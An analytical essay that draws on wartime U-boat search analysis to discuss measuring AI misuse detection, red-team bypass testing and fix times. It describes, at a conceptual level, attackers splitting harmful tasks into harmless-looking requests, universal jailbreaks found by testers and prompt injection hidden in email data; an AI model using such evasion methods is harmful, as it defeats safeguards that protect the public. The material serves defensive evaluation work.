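U-boats hid more where they expected aircraft. *Offensive Search* compares American patrols at different distances from their bases in Morocco. For each zone, the analysts assumed that an aircraft in effect searched a strip of sea 5 miles wide (its sweep width). From this, the hours flown and the density of U-boats, they calculated how many U-boats the aircraft should have found. They then worked out what sweep width would have produced the actual number of contacts.

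| Distance from base (miles) | Expected contacts | Actual contacts | Effective sweep width (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 83 | 5 | 0.3 |
| 200–400 | 58 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 400–600 | 30 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 600–800 | 20 | 6 | 1.5 |

The aircraft made 7 per cent of the contacts the analysts expected within 400 miles of base, and 32 per cent further out. The counts are small, but chance would very rarely produce a difference this large. Sternhell and Thorndike thought the U-boats probably took fewer precautions far from land. The analysts may also have overestimated how many U-boats were close to shore, which would make the sweep width there look too small.

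All these widths are far below the 17 miles that one American radar achieved off Morocco, partly because they are based on every U-boat in the zone, including submerged ones that neither radar nor lookouts could find.

Morse and Kimball report that in another region, an hour of flying in the outermost zone produced about ten times as many contacts as an hour in the zone nearest the shore. But less than 1 per cent of the flying was in the outermost zone and three-quarters was in the nearest, so most contacts were close to shore. An officer who looked only at the raw number of contacts might have sent even more aircraft there.

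The analysts calculated that moving 2,000 flying hours a month to the outer zone would roughly double the region's contacts if the U-boats did not react. When the command moved some of the flying outwards, the U-boats there soon became more cautious. Contacts in the outer zone fell to 4 or 5 per 1,000 hours, which was still about three times the inshore figure. The change was therefore worthwhile, but the estimate was too optimistic because it was based on U-boats that did not yet expect aircraft.

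An AI company may see the same pattern if it watches its consumer app closely but seldom checks accounts that use its API. If it moves reviewers to the API, they will probably find a lot of misuse in the first month and less once attackers notice the bans. The company may still have reason to keep checking the app. Morse and Kimball noted that patrols had uses besides making contacts, and other considerations favoured flying near the shore.

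### A sample chosen by the detector

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second.

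The researchers studied only accounts that Anthropic had found through automated safeguards or its own investigations, and that contained enough detail to classify the attackers' techniques. This selection may favour high-risk accounts, because someone who spends days inside a compromised network probably leaves more to analyse than someone who asks for one script.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. A fairly modest change in detection would be enough to explain it. Suppose a third of all attackers were at medium risk or higher throughout the year, and every attacker was equally likely to enter the study in the first half. If the medium- and higher-risk attackers became about two and a half times as likely to enter as low-risk ones in the second half, their share of the sample would rise to 56 per cent without any change in the attackers.

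The researchers also argue that attackers changed. More of the accounts asked for help working inside networks that someone had already broken into, such as finding valid user accounts. This is some evidence of a real change, but it comes from the same selected accounts. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) describes the rise more cautiously, as "consistent with" AI helping to make attackers more dangerous. Running the same detectors, with the same selection rule, on stored records from both halves of the year would better separate the two explanations.

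The study is more useful as a minimum count. For example, 54 of the accounts used Claude to help move from one computer to another inside a network, so at least 54 accounts did this during the year. That is 6.5 per cent of the accounts in the study, but the share among all hackers who use Claude could be higher or lower, because those who do this may be easier or harder to catch than the rest.

Anthropic has since used the results to improve its detectors so that they catch more of the techniques associated with high risk scores. A later sample of banned accounts will therefore probably contain more high-risk ones, even if attackers do nothing new. The scores also draw partly on the company's safety classifiers, so changing those classifiers could change the scores.

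A lack of detected cases is also hard to interpret. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes later cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos-class models. These models' stronger safeguards may have kept attackers away, or attackers may have hidden their misuse better. Fable 5 was also on sale for less than three of those nine months, so there was less time for anyone to misuse it or get caught.

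People outside the company can do little to settle such questions. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a blog post on testing misuse detectors, says it was written without access to the monitoring systems of leading AI companies, so it cannot measure how much those systems miss.

### Estimating the misuse that nobody detected

A company can adapt the sweep rate by replacing the density of U-boats with the prevalence of misuse:

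adjusted detection rate = misusing accounts found ÷ (accounts reviewed × estimated prevalence)

If reviewers picked accounts at random and never made a mistake, the rate would be 1. A rate of 20 means that filters and other leads help reviewers find 20 times as many misusing accounts for the same effort. Effort here means the number of accounts reviewed, for the same reason that Waddington preferred miles to hours. A reviewer who watches one account all day adds hours without covering more accounts, like the blimp that stayed over one patch of sea.

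The comparison works best between months with similar amounts of reviewing. Reviewers normally start with the most suspicious accounts, so twice as many reviewers will usually find less than twice as much. The adjusted rate would then fall even though the detectors were as good as before.

Prevalence is difficult to estimate. One method is a random audit, in which staff examine accounts whether or not a detector has flagged them. If 0.1 per cent of accounts are misusing the model, an audit of 10,000 should find about ten. With so few cases, the true prevalence could easily be half the estimate or nearly double it. To match the 20 per cent accuracy of the best U-boat estimates, the company would have to audit about 100,000 accounts.

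Estimating misuse with planted test accounts takes far less reading. Testers open accounts and misuse the model in known ways without telling the detection team. If a detector catches 20 per cent of the planted accounts and 200 accounts belonging to real misusers, the company can estimate that real misusers have 1,000 accounts in total. This assumes that real misuse is as easy to detect as planted misuse.

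A company can also compare two independent detectors, such as one that analyzes conversations and one that analyzes payments. If the second catches a quarter of the accounts that the first caught, it presumably catches about a quarter of all accounts involved in misuse. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

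In an invented example, a service has a million accounts, of which 1,000 misuse its model. The company audits 100,000 accounts at random and runs two independent detectors. Then half the attackers switch to a method that neither the auditors nor the detectors recognise. The planted accounts keep imitating the old method.

| Way of estimating | Before the switch | Estimate | After the switch | Estimate |
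|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Auditors find 100 in a tenth of all accounts | 1,000 | They find 50 | 500 |
| Planted accounts | Main detector catches 10 of 50 planted accounts and 200 real ones | 1,000 | It catches 10 of 50 and 100 real ones | 500 |
| Overlap | Detectors catch 200 and 250 accounts, with 50 in common | 1,000 | They catch 100 and 125, with 25 in common | 500 |

All three estimates fall to 500, although there are still 1,000 misusing accounts, because all three leave out the same attackers. An executive might mistake their agreement for strong evidence that misuse has halved.

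Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 of the accounts flagged by the main detector each month. Before the switch, they find 200 misusing accounts, and the adjusted detection rate is 200 ÷ (10,000 × 0.001), or 20. Afterwards, they find 100 and estimated prevalence is 0.05 per cent, so the adjusted rate is still 20. True prevalence is still 0.1 per cent, so the true rate has fallen to 10. As in the Bay in July 1943, the estimated number of attackers is half the true number, which makes detection look twice as good as it is.

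Adaptation can also make the estimates too high. A random audit, like a count of bans, counts one person's ten accounts as ten cases. Planted accounts lead to an overestimate if testers imitate the best-hidden methods while most attackers still use obvious ones. The overlap method overestimates misuse if each detector catches a different kind of attacker, because few accounts then appear on both lists. The overlap is also too small if the first detector bans accounts before the second can examine them, so both should work from the same stored records.

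The company can correct some of these errors later. When it discovers a new method of misuse, it can search its old audit samples for that method and revise the earlier estimates, much as McCue did with the German records. It should also add the new method to its planted accounts. Until then, it can recalculate the detection rate using half and double the estimated prevalence. In the example, doubling the prevalence after the switch would cut the rate from 20 to 10, so the company should not claim that detection has held up.

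### Misuse spread over many requests

The hidden half of the attackers in that example might be splitting a harmful task into many harmless-looking requests. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (Brown et al., 2025, revised April 2026) tests how well detectors find people who do this. The researchers collected biology and cybersecurity questions that leading models consistently refused to answer and that weaker, freely available models could not answer well. An AI model then broke these questions, along with others that leading models normally answer, into smaller ones, and the detectors had to tell the two groups apart.

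Each score below is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. A detector that guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. For comparison, the first column of scores is for jailbreaks, attempts to get a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse.

| Detector | Jailbreaks, judged one request at a time | Divided tasks, judged one request at a time | Divided tasks, judged by user |
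|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B, as released | 0.71 | 0.60 | – |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B, trained on the attacks | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-70B | – | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The detector recognised divided tasks little better than chance until the researchers trained it on examples. Judging users rather than single requests helped the larger model much more than the smaller one. For each user, the system kept up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from a history of 10 to 400, and the model judged them together. A simpler version that kept only the most recent requests worked well when many of a user's requests were harmful, but failed when few were.

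A score of 0.86 means that, on average, 14 per cent of harmless users look more suspicious than a harmful one. In a service with a million users, that is about 140,000 people. The real number would probably be lower, because the harmless users in this test asked about sensitive subjects and most customers don't.

In other ways the test favours the defender. The researchers trained the smaller detector on a fifth of the attacks it would face, whereas a company cannot train on a method it has not seen. They also assumed that the company could trace every request to the right person. Even so, Brown and colleagues found that an attacker who adapted to the defence could cause many more false positives in every detector they tested.

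A company's audits should therefore choose users at random and read their whole histories, because an auditor who reads single requests will miss most divided tasks and underestimate prevalence. If a history takes 30 times as long to read as a single request, staff who could have audited 100,000 requests will have time for only about 3,300 users. If 0.1 per cent of users misuse the model, the staff should expect to find about three of them.

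## Following results while both sides change

To find out whether a new radar had worked, analysts had to compare results over many months while both sides were changing their tactics, routes and equipment. British air patrols over the Bay of Biscay, which began in September 1941, left an unusually full record of both the results and the changes. The patrols aimed to watch a stretch of water so wide that no U-boat could cross it without surfacing to recharge its batteries.

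### The radar contest, 1942 to 1944

By December 1941, U-boats were surfacing in the Bay only at night. Metre-wave radar could find them in the dark but lost them over the last mile because the echo returned too quickly for the set to switch from transmitting to receiving. Squadron Leader Humphrey Leigh, working outside official channels, designed a searchlight to cover that last mile. Bombers began night patrols with the Leigh Light in June 1942, or possibly in May. Only about ten aircraft carried it that summer.

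The Germans had taken a radar set from a bomber that crashed in Tunisia in the spring. They adapted a French receiver, known as Metox, to pick up the radar's signal, and fitted the receiver to most U-boats by the end of the year. McCue dates the start of this work to July in one place and to September in another.

In February 1943 the British began introducing radar with a ten-centimetre wavelength, which Metox could not detect. The German staff blamed other devices and did not recognise the new radar until September. Meanwhile, in April, Admiral Dönitz ordered U-boats to cross the Bay on the surface by day, when they could see aircraft and shoot back, and to submerge at night, but their guns were too weak to stop heavy aircraft. In June the boats began to cross in groups of three to five, because one aircraft carried only enough weapons to sink one of them. The British then flew in loose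 formation, so any crew that found a group could call the others.

Dönitz next ordered maximum submergence, which he had tried and dropped the year before. In August he cut back sailings for a month and sent the remaining boats through Spanish waters. The first version of Naxos, a receiver for centimetre radar, had failed in May, and a better one appeared in October. *German Search Receivers and Radar*, a US Navy history that draws on deciphered U-boat messages, describes it as effective only from February 1944, when it received a new aerial. The snorkel came into use at about the same time, and U-boats then had little need to surface.

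*Offensive Search* divides the results into three periods, in which aircraft sighted an average of 43, 13 and 60 per cent of U-boat crossings. The table below splits the last of these periods in two and adds the six months that followed, using McCue's figures from German records. A month's figure can exceed 100 per cent because aircraft could sight the same boat more than once.

| Period | Main changes | Flying hours per month | Sightings per 100 crossings (Allied estimate) | Sightings per 100 crossings (German records) |
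|---|---|---|---|---|
| June – Sept 1942 | Night patrols with metre-wave radar and Leigh Light | 3,400 | 43 | 50 |
| Oct 1942 – Jan 1943 | Most U-boats receive Metox | 3,800 | 13 | 16 |
| Feb – Apr 1943 | Aircraft receive centimetre radar | 4,400 | 36 | 38 |
| May – July 1943 | U-boats cross on the surface by day, then return to maximum submergence | 6,650 | 94 | 92 |
| Aug 1943 – Jan 1944 | Maximum submergence, Spanish route, Naxos | 6,500 | – | 22 |

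The German records confirm the pattern, but the 60 per cent average for February to July 1943 hides a rise from about 30 to over 100. That rise was due partly to more flying, not only to centimetre radar. Aircraft flew about twice as many hours from May to July 1943 as they had the previous summer. For every 1,000 hours flown in a month, they made about 14 sightings per 100 crossings, compared with 15 in the summer of 1942. By this measure, the patrols had only regained the effectiveness they had lost over the winter.

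Dönitz's order to surface by day must also have helped, since lookouts could now see U-boats that had previously crossed in the dark. The analysts had calculated that 1,800 flying hours a month with centimetre radar would be enough to sight every crossing, but in June 1943 it took 5,900 hours. Sternhell and Thorndike attributed the difference to the many aircraft that did not yet have the new radar.

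### What caused the drop in late 1942

*Offensive Search* says the chief reason for the drop in sightings was "undoubtedly" the search receivers, though winter may have contributed. The next chapter of the same report, *Employment of Search Radar in Relations to Enemy Countermeasures*, treats this explanation as less certain. It compares the Bay with the waters around Trinidad, where some aircraft used radar and others did not. If U-boats had been picking up radar signals and diving, the aircraft with radar should have found fewer of them than those without. But between August 1942 and January 1943, the aircraft with radar had the higher effective search rate, 241 square miles an hour compared with 127.

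U-boats may have used Metox much less effectively near Trinidad, or something else, such as the season, may have caused the drop in the Bay. Sternhell and Thorndike suggested a third possibility. The few aircraft with Leigh Lights may have frightened U-boats into surfacing by day, which was more dangerous, and Metox may then have given crews the confidence to surface at night again. Sightings would then have fallen even if the receiver seldom gave a useful warning.

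McCue reads the wartime analysts as attributing the drop to some factor other than Metox. The radar chapter doesn't go that far. It casts doubt on whether Metox was a very effective receiver, but says it is still "in a sense, fair to say that Metox caused the change".

The Trinidad figures are also less clear month by month. From September to November, aircraft with radar made 5.3 contacts per 1,000 hours and those without it made 2.3. In December and January, both groups made about 1.5. Radar may have lost its advantage because more U-boats had Metox by then. But the aircraft with radar made only four contacts in those two months, and they had shown no advantage in August either.

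The range of the receiver is also disputed. *German Search Receivers and Radar* puts it at about 6 miles, while another estimate is 10 to 15. The older British radar found U-boats at about 5 miles in practice. An aircraft at 150 knots covers a mile in 24 seconds, so a 6-mile receiver would have given a crew less than half a minute's extra warning, and a 15-mile receiver about four minutes. The same history says Metox worked for some time, because U-boats' radio messages in November and December were full of radar warnings. The messages show that the receiver picked up signals, but not how often a boat escaped as a result.

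McCue's German data make it less likely that sightings were low because U-boats avoided aircraft by spending more time submerged. That would have slowed their crossings. The average crossing time was about 61 hours from June to September 1942. It rose to 80 hours in October but was back to about 60 in December and January, when sightings were still very low.

Metox therefore probably caused much of the drop, but it is uncertain whether it did so by warning crews or by giving them confidence. The answer would have affected what the British should do next. If Metox was detecting their radar in time, they needed a new wavelength. If it only encouraged crews to surface at night, more aircraft with Leigh Lights might have been enough.

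Coastal Command had tested a similar suspicion a year earlier. In August 1941, aircraft without radar seemed to sight more U-boats than aircraft with it, and some people suspected that the U-boats could detect the signal. Crews off Brest switched their radar off in alternate weeks. They made three contacts in 528 hours with it off and eight in 541 hours with it on. A split at least that favourable to radar would occur by chance about one time in nine, so the trial did not prove that radar helped. But it gave no evidence that radar was driving U-boats away, and later intelligence confirmed that they had no receivers at that time. Unlike the comparison between Trinidad and the Bay, the trial compared results from the same waters and season.

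### Adjusting for the seasons

The British usually introduced new equipment in spring, and German countermeasures tended to follow in autumn. Longer days, rather than the new equipment, could therefore explain why aircraft found more U-boats in summer. Wartime analysts knew this but did not adjust their figures for it. McCue did so after the war, in two ways.

One was to split the series of monthly sweep rates into regular waves of different lengths and remove the wave that repeated every year. This also removes part of the effect of any radar that happened to arrive in spring, as McCue acknowledges. The other was to fit a straight line relating the sweep rate to the length of the day:

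sweep rate = 16 × hours of daylight − 42

In the Bay, the day lasts about 15½ hours in June and 8½ in December, so the equation predicts about 206 square miles an hour in June and 94 in December. The actual rates varied far more than that, and daylight explained only 14 per cent of their variance. With so few months, a link this strong would appear by chance about one time in fifteen. The equation also gives a negative sweep rate for any day shorter than about 2½ hours, which is physically impossible.

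McCue concluded that equipment and tactics had affected the sweep rate, because the adjusted rate still rose and fell at about the right times. However, they do not explain all of the remaining 86 per cent of the variance. Some of it came from bad weather, errors in the data and luck, especially in months with few sightings.

The equation is more useful for examining a single change. According to the German records, the sweep rate averaged about 230 from June to September 1942 and about 60 over the next four months. The days were about five hours shorter in the second period, which would lower the predicted rate by about 80. Daylight therefore explains a little less than half the fall, and possibly less, since the equation's estimate for daylight may include some of the effect of equipment. The timing is also evidence against the season as the main cause. The rate dropped from 213 in September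 to 61 in October and then stayed close to 60 until January, even though the days kept getting shorter until late December.

### How long an advantage lasted

McCue also tested whether good months tended to follow good months. After the seasonal adjustment, sweep rates up to four months apart were fairly similar, while those further apart showed no clear relation. McCue inferred, with limited confidence, that something disrupted the contest about every five months. The correlations narrowly missed the usual standard of significance, as unrelated figures would produce correlations this strong slightly more than one time in twenty.

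In a second calculation, McCue estimated how the sweep rate typically changed after an innovation. He gave every innovation the same weight, spread over the months in which it came into service. British radars raised the rate at once, and German countermeasures lowered it. The effect disappeared between one and two months later, and the rate then swung above and below its old level by smaller and smaller amounts. The effect of maximum submergence lasted longer.

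The evidence for this is thin. The British average comes from only two radars. The response curve covers 24 months after an innovation, and McCue derived it from about as many months of data, so almost no data was left to check it. The effects of at least seven important changes in the period also overlapped. McCue counted the Leigh Light patrols from May rather than June, partly because the sweep rate rose in May. Another source supports that date, but choosing it this way makes the effect look more immediate.

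The 25 monthly figures can still show sudden, large changes. At September's sweep rate, aircraft would have made about 63 sightings in October 1942, but they made 18. At July's rate, they would have made 35 in August 1943, but they made 7. Chance is very unlikely to explain either fall. However, in August 1943 the U-boats were submerging more and taking a different route, and Dönitz had banned Metox, so the figures alone cannot show how much each change contributed to that month's fall.

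Even a short-lived advantage could matter a great deal. Aircraft sank 44 submarines in the Bay between January 1942 and January 1944, 24 of them in the three months from May to July 1943.

A countermeasure may do less than people fear. From earlier months' results, the analysts expected 149 night contacts with centimetre radar between October 1943 and January 1944. Aircraft sighted 46 U-boats, and another 65 probable ones disappeared from the radar before the crews could see them. Naxos therefore reduced sightings by at most 69 per cent, and probably by less, because some of the shortfall probably came from U-boats staying submerged. Several squadrons still turned their radar off. *Employment of Search Radar in Relations to Enemy Countermeasures* calls this a mistake, because crews could normally search several times as much sea with radar as by eye.

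The snorkel was far more effective, and the Allies had not overcome it by the end of the war. In trials, it cut the area that radar could search by 75 to 95 per cent. On patrols near the British Isles from November 1944 to March 1945, aircraft with radar in effect searched a strip only a tenth of a mile wide, about 1 per cent of the width for a surfaced boat.

### Keeping a log

An AI company has to track how well its safeguards work while conditions change even faster. OpenAI published its safety report for GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026 and released GPT-6 Astra eight weeks later. If misuse reports decrease between two such dates, the company needs to know what else changed.

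The company should therefore log every change to the model, its safeguards and its usage policy as it happens, with the date, the customers affected and when the change reaches all of them. Recording the dates before seeing the results avoids the problem McCue had with May and June 1942. The log should also include outside events, such as a published bypass or a competitor's new model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* predicts that attackers refused by one model will try several others, so the company's safeguards could appear to have improved when attackers have only moved to a new model with weak safeguards.

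OpenAI reports in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that the safeguards against hacking on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. An analyst who had the number of blocks but not the log might conclude that attacks had risen tenfold.

Changes to the tests belong in the log too. OpenAI merged its separate tests for hate and harassment, and it warns that scores in different safety reports are not generally comparable because its policies, grading and test data change. It partly addresses this by running older models on the current tests and reporting their scores beside the new model's.

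OpenAI also tries to predict how often a new model will break its rules in ordinary use. It takes past conversations from users who allow this, has the new model rewrite the last reply, and counts the violations. When it compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 this way, it predicted that violations involving sexual content would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of replies. Since both models answer the same kind of conversations, the difference should mostly come from the models rather than their users. But the method cannot predict how attackers will respond to the new model, because people wrote those messages to an older one. OpenAI also could not fairly check its earlier predictions for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the method too much since making them.

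### One fixed test and one renewed test

A company needs two tests to tell a change in its safeguards from a change in the attacks. The fixed test is a static test that the company repeats unchanged. The renewed test is an adaptive test that uses the same amount of effort each time. The table gives the most likely explanation for each combination of results.

| Success rate on the fixed test | Success rate on the renewed test | Most likely explanation |
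|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Higher | Attackers have found new methods |
| Higher | Higher | A change to the model or safeguards has weakened them |
| Lower | Unchanged | The company has fixed known attacks but not the underlying weakness |
| Lower | Lower | The safeguards have improved more generally |

The testers may also change when the test is renewed. To check for this, the company can keep a copy of an older version of the model and have the new testers attack both versions. Wartime analysts could not make this kind of comparison, because they could not send the aircraft of 1943 against the U-boats of 1942. Suppose testers needed ten hours to get past the March version, and in September a new team gets past the current version in five hours and the March version in two. The safeguards have improved, because the new team needs longer to get past the current version, but the testers have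 improved even more. Without the new team's time on the March version, the drop from ten hours to five would make the safeguards appear weaker.

A fixed test eventually becomes too easy. One of OpenAI's tests uses known attacks that hide instructions in data from connected services, such as email. These attacks usually come from outsiders rather than the model's user. GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9 per cent of them, GPT-5.2 resisted 97.1 per cent, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all of them. The test can still detect if a later model is worse, but it can't detect further improvement. In August 2026 OpenAI added results from an AI attacker that it trains to find new attacks.

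The two tests can also give very different impressions of the same model. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of computing time on powerful chips to search for universal bypasses of GPT-5.6. With the best one, an attacker could complete 83 per cent of a set of hacking tasks if nothing blocked the model's answers. The first version of the safeguards cut this to 10 per cent, and further fixes cut it to zero. The AI Security Institute, however, found universal bypasses for hacking in every round of its own tests, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the bypasses the institute reported, but the institute still expected further testing to find similar ones.

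The institute had also tested the previous model. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found a bypass that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. Neither model's safeguards could keep out experts, but we can't tell whether GPT-5.6 was harder to get past without knowing how many hours the testers spent in each round. The testers also had help that real attackers lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and immediate feedback from its filters.

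The UK AI Security Institute does have a comparison over time for biological misuse, where testers' effort rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. A government statement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as an improvement "between model generations", which could sound like a general trend, but the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* limits the finding to certain models and kinds of request. Testing a third model in the same way would show whether the improvement was continuing.

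Companies can also invite government testers back before a model is finished. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic gave American and British government researchers access to its Claude systems at different stages of development, and that the researchers found a new universal bypass. Testing at several stages makes it easier to see which change introduced or removed a weakness.

### From bypass to fix

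For each bypass, the company should record when someone first used it, when the company detected it, when a fix reached all customers and when a new test confirmed that the fix worked. The company may have to find the date of first use later by searching old conversations.

The Germans took roughly three months to answer night patrols by radar aircraft, from June 1942 to the first use of the Metox receiver that September. They took more than a year to answer centimetre radar, because they needed about seven months to recognise it and another five to seven to produce a receiver that worked well. A faster design team would have shortened only the time it took to produce the receiver.

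Published repair times for AI are usually counted from when somebody reports a problem. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) describes two security flaws that a US government testing centre found in an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks online. An attacker could use them to take control of a user's session, and a test attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of the report. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it addressed everything that four outside testing companies found before launch. The companies began testing on 3 June and the safety report appeared on 9 July, so no repair can have taken longer than about five weeks.

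These figures suggest that developers can act quickly on a known problem. They don't show how long attackers use a bypass before the developer learns of it. Outside researchers could shorten that delay, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that they need better ways to report what they find. One of its authors found tens to hundreds of universal bypasses in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques.

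A rough calculation shows which delay matters most. Suppose attackers start looking for a new bypass as soon as the company fixes the last one. The safeguard is open from the moment they find one until the next fix, so:

share of time open = (time to detect + time to fix) ÷ (time to find a bypass + time to detect + time to fix)

| Case | Time to find a bypass | Time to detect it | Time to fix it | Share of time open |
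|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 hours | 3 days | 1 day | 94% |
| Faster repair | 6 hours | 3 days | 1 hour | 92% |
| Faster detection | 6 hours | 12 hours | 1 day | 86% |
| Safeguard harder to bypass | 10 days | 3 days | 1 day | 29% |

When attackers can find a new bypass in six hours, even very fast repairs make little difference. The company would gain much more from a safeguard that takes ten days to get past, because it would be closed most of the time. The calculation assumes that only one working bypass exists at a time and that all attackers learn of it immediately. If several exist at once, the safeguard could be open even more of the time. If the attackers who find a bypass keep it to themselves, most other attackers remain blocked.

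### When to test again

The company can decide how often to repeat its tests by measuring how quickly results get worse after a fix. In an invented example, new attacks reach 5 per cent of harmful goals just after a fix, 10 per cent after four weeks and 20 per cent after eight. If the rate doubles every four weeks, it will pass the company's limit of 15 per cent after a little over six weeks. Testing and repair together take two weeks, so the next test should start about four weeks after the fix.

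To measure the decline, the company needs several results before the advantage disappears. If a new filter's effect lasts six weeks, monthly tests will measure it only once or twice, while weekly tests would give about six results. Having too few results was one of McCue's difficulties. Each weekly test should also be large enough that chance does not hide the change. With 100 goals and a true success rate of 10 per cent, the result could easily fall between 5 and 16 per cent, so a rise from 5 to 10 per cent could be missed. With 400 goals, the range would narrow to about 7 to 13 per cent.

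Attackers can change suddenly, so testing at a fixed interval is not enough. The Allies sighted an estimated 43 per cent of U-boat crossings in September 1942 and 19 per cent in October. A company that had tested at the end of September and waited three months would have missed most of the bad period. Companies should also run the renewed test after any major entry in their log, and whenever detections fall sharply without an obvious reason.

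## Counting what evasion costs the attacker

A sharp fall in detections can also mean that the safeguards are working. Attackers may have become harder to find by switching to a slower or more expensive method, and may now do less harm than when defenders were catching more of them. To tell whether this has happened, an evaluator has to estimate what the attackers gave up by switching, which the defenders' own records don't contain.

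U-boats that stayed submerged in the Bay of Biscay took longer to cross it. McCue reproduces the wartime figures for crossing the Bay at four levels of caution. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the extra crossing time for each hour less on the surface, compared with the row above.

| Hours on the surface | Total hours to cross | Extra hours per surface hour avoided |
|---|---|---|
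| 30 | 30 | – |
| 21 | 42 | 1.3 |
| 14 | 71 | 4.1 |
| 13 | 125 | 54 |

A submerged U-boat used more electricity per mile the faster it went, so it could make itself safer by travelling more slowly and spending less time recharging on the surface. It had to give up only a little speed to save the first few hours of recharging, but had to slow to a crawl to save the last one.

By McCue's figures, a U-boat could stay at sea for about 40 days without refuelling and spent up to 12 days travelling each way beyond the Bay. That left about 13 days for hunting in the patrol area if each crossing of the Bay took 42 hours, but only about six if it took 125. Boats also sank ships they met on the way, so their sinkings fell by less than half, but a commander who followed the order for maximum submergence still gave up much of his hunting time to stay hard to see.

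### The circulation model

Lost time helped the Allies only if U-boats sank fewer ships because of it. To estimate how many fewer, McCue built a model of the whole Atlantic campaign from January 1942 to January 1944.

It grew out of a simpler wartime model, described by Morse and Kimball, that compared bombing U-boat factories with bombing the repair bases in France. The earlier model tracked only the number of boats in the Atlantic and the number in the bases. In a run that started with 100 boats at sea and 50 in port, stopping all growth of the fleet made little difference in the short run, but cutting repair capacity to a quarter noticeably reduced the number at sea within a few months. Morse and Kimball warned that their analysis was far too simple to represent the real campaign. The model also treated U-boat losses as a fixed monthly number, so it could not show what air patrols achieved.

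McCue's model moves U-boats around a circuit in monthly steps:

1. New boats from Germany join those already in the Atlantic.
2. Boats at sea hunt for convoys, except while they are travelling. The model works out how much sea they search and how many convoys they should sight, and counts 0.8 merchant ships sunk for each sighting.
3. Escorts sink some of the attackers. They sink 0.2 U-boats per convoyed merchant ship lost at the start of 1942, rising to 0.8 two years later. Accidents and mines destroy another 2 per cent of the boats at sea each month.
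4. Some boats stay out for another month. A tanker U-boat can resupply ten of them, and a quarter of the fleet can manage without.
5. The rest head for France across the Bay, where aircraft sink a share of them. The share depends on the hours flown, how well the aircraft search and how long the boats take to cross.
6. The survivors go into port for repair.
7. Repaired boats cross the Bay again, at the same risk per hour, and rejoin the hunt.

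Repair was the bottleneck. The model calculates it as:

boats repaired in a month = 40 × (1 − e^(−boats in port ÷ 40))

Here e is about 2.718. With 40 boats in port, the yards repair about 25 a month. With 80 in port, they repair only 35. They can never repair more than 40 a month. Different kinds of damage need different workshops, so some workshops have a queue while others are idle. McCue compares the process to dropping buttons at random into the compartments of a box. In the model, 93 boats are in port by December 1943 and the yards repair 36 a month, so a returning boat could expect to wait about two and a half months.

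McCue's model uses a different method for merchant ships sailing alone, estimating their losses from a curve fitted to the actual losses. The curve is based on the assumption that the number of these ships fell steadily as more joined convoys.

### Alternative histories

With historical tactics and equipment, U-boats sink 1,707 merchant ships in the model, compared with 1,650 in reality. McCue then changed one thing at a time.

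| Change | Merchant ships sunk | Difference from base |
|---|---|---|
| None (base case) | 1,707 | – |
| Naxos receiver in service by April 1943 | 1,714 | +7 |
| Maximum submergence throughout | 1,568 | −139 |
| Medium submergence throughout | 1,792 | +85 |
| Surfaced crossing throughout | 1,822 | +115 |

McCue gives the difference for maximum submergence as 39 in the table and almost 40 in the text, but 1,707 minus 1,568 is 139. The total of 1,568 seems to be right, because the separate counts for that run, 1,296 ships sailing alone and 271 in convoy, add up to 1,567. The corrected difference makes the case against permanent submergence much stronger.

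Introducing the Naxos search receiver earlier would have made almost no difference. The German air force had recovered a centimetre-wave radar by March 1943, six months before the navy understood that such sets were behind its losses. McCue quotes Morse and Kimball's suspicion of a "criminal lack of liaison" between the two services' technical staffs. Yet in the model, Germany would have achieved only seven more sinkings without the delay, because many of the boats that Naxos saved would have joined the queue for repair.

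The same queue affects the value of sinking a U-boat. McCue ran a version of the model in which U-boats sink 1,703 merchant ships in the base case, then removed the air patrols over the Bay. If the U-boats kept submerging as before, they sank only 26 more ships than in the base case. If they crossed on the surface instead, they sank 145 more than in the base case. About four-fifths of the patrols' benefit therefore came from slowing U-boats down rather than from sinking them.

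In the base case, aircraft sink more than 80 U-boats in the Bay, so those 26 ships come to about a third of a ship per U-boat sunk. Morse and Kimball had credited each sinking with eight ships. The difference is partly because the model stops in January 1944, only a few months after most of the boats were lost. Their figure also assumes that a surviving boat would have returned to sea promptly, which was often impossible by 1943.

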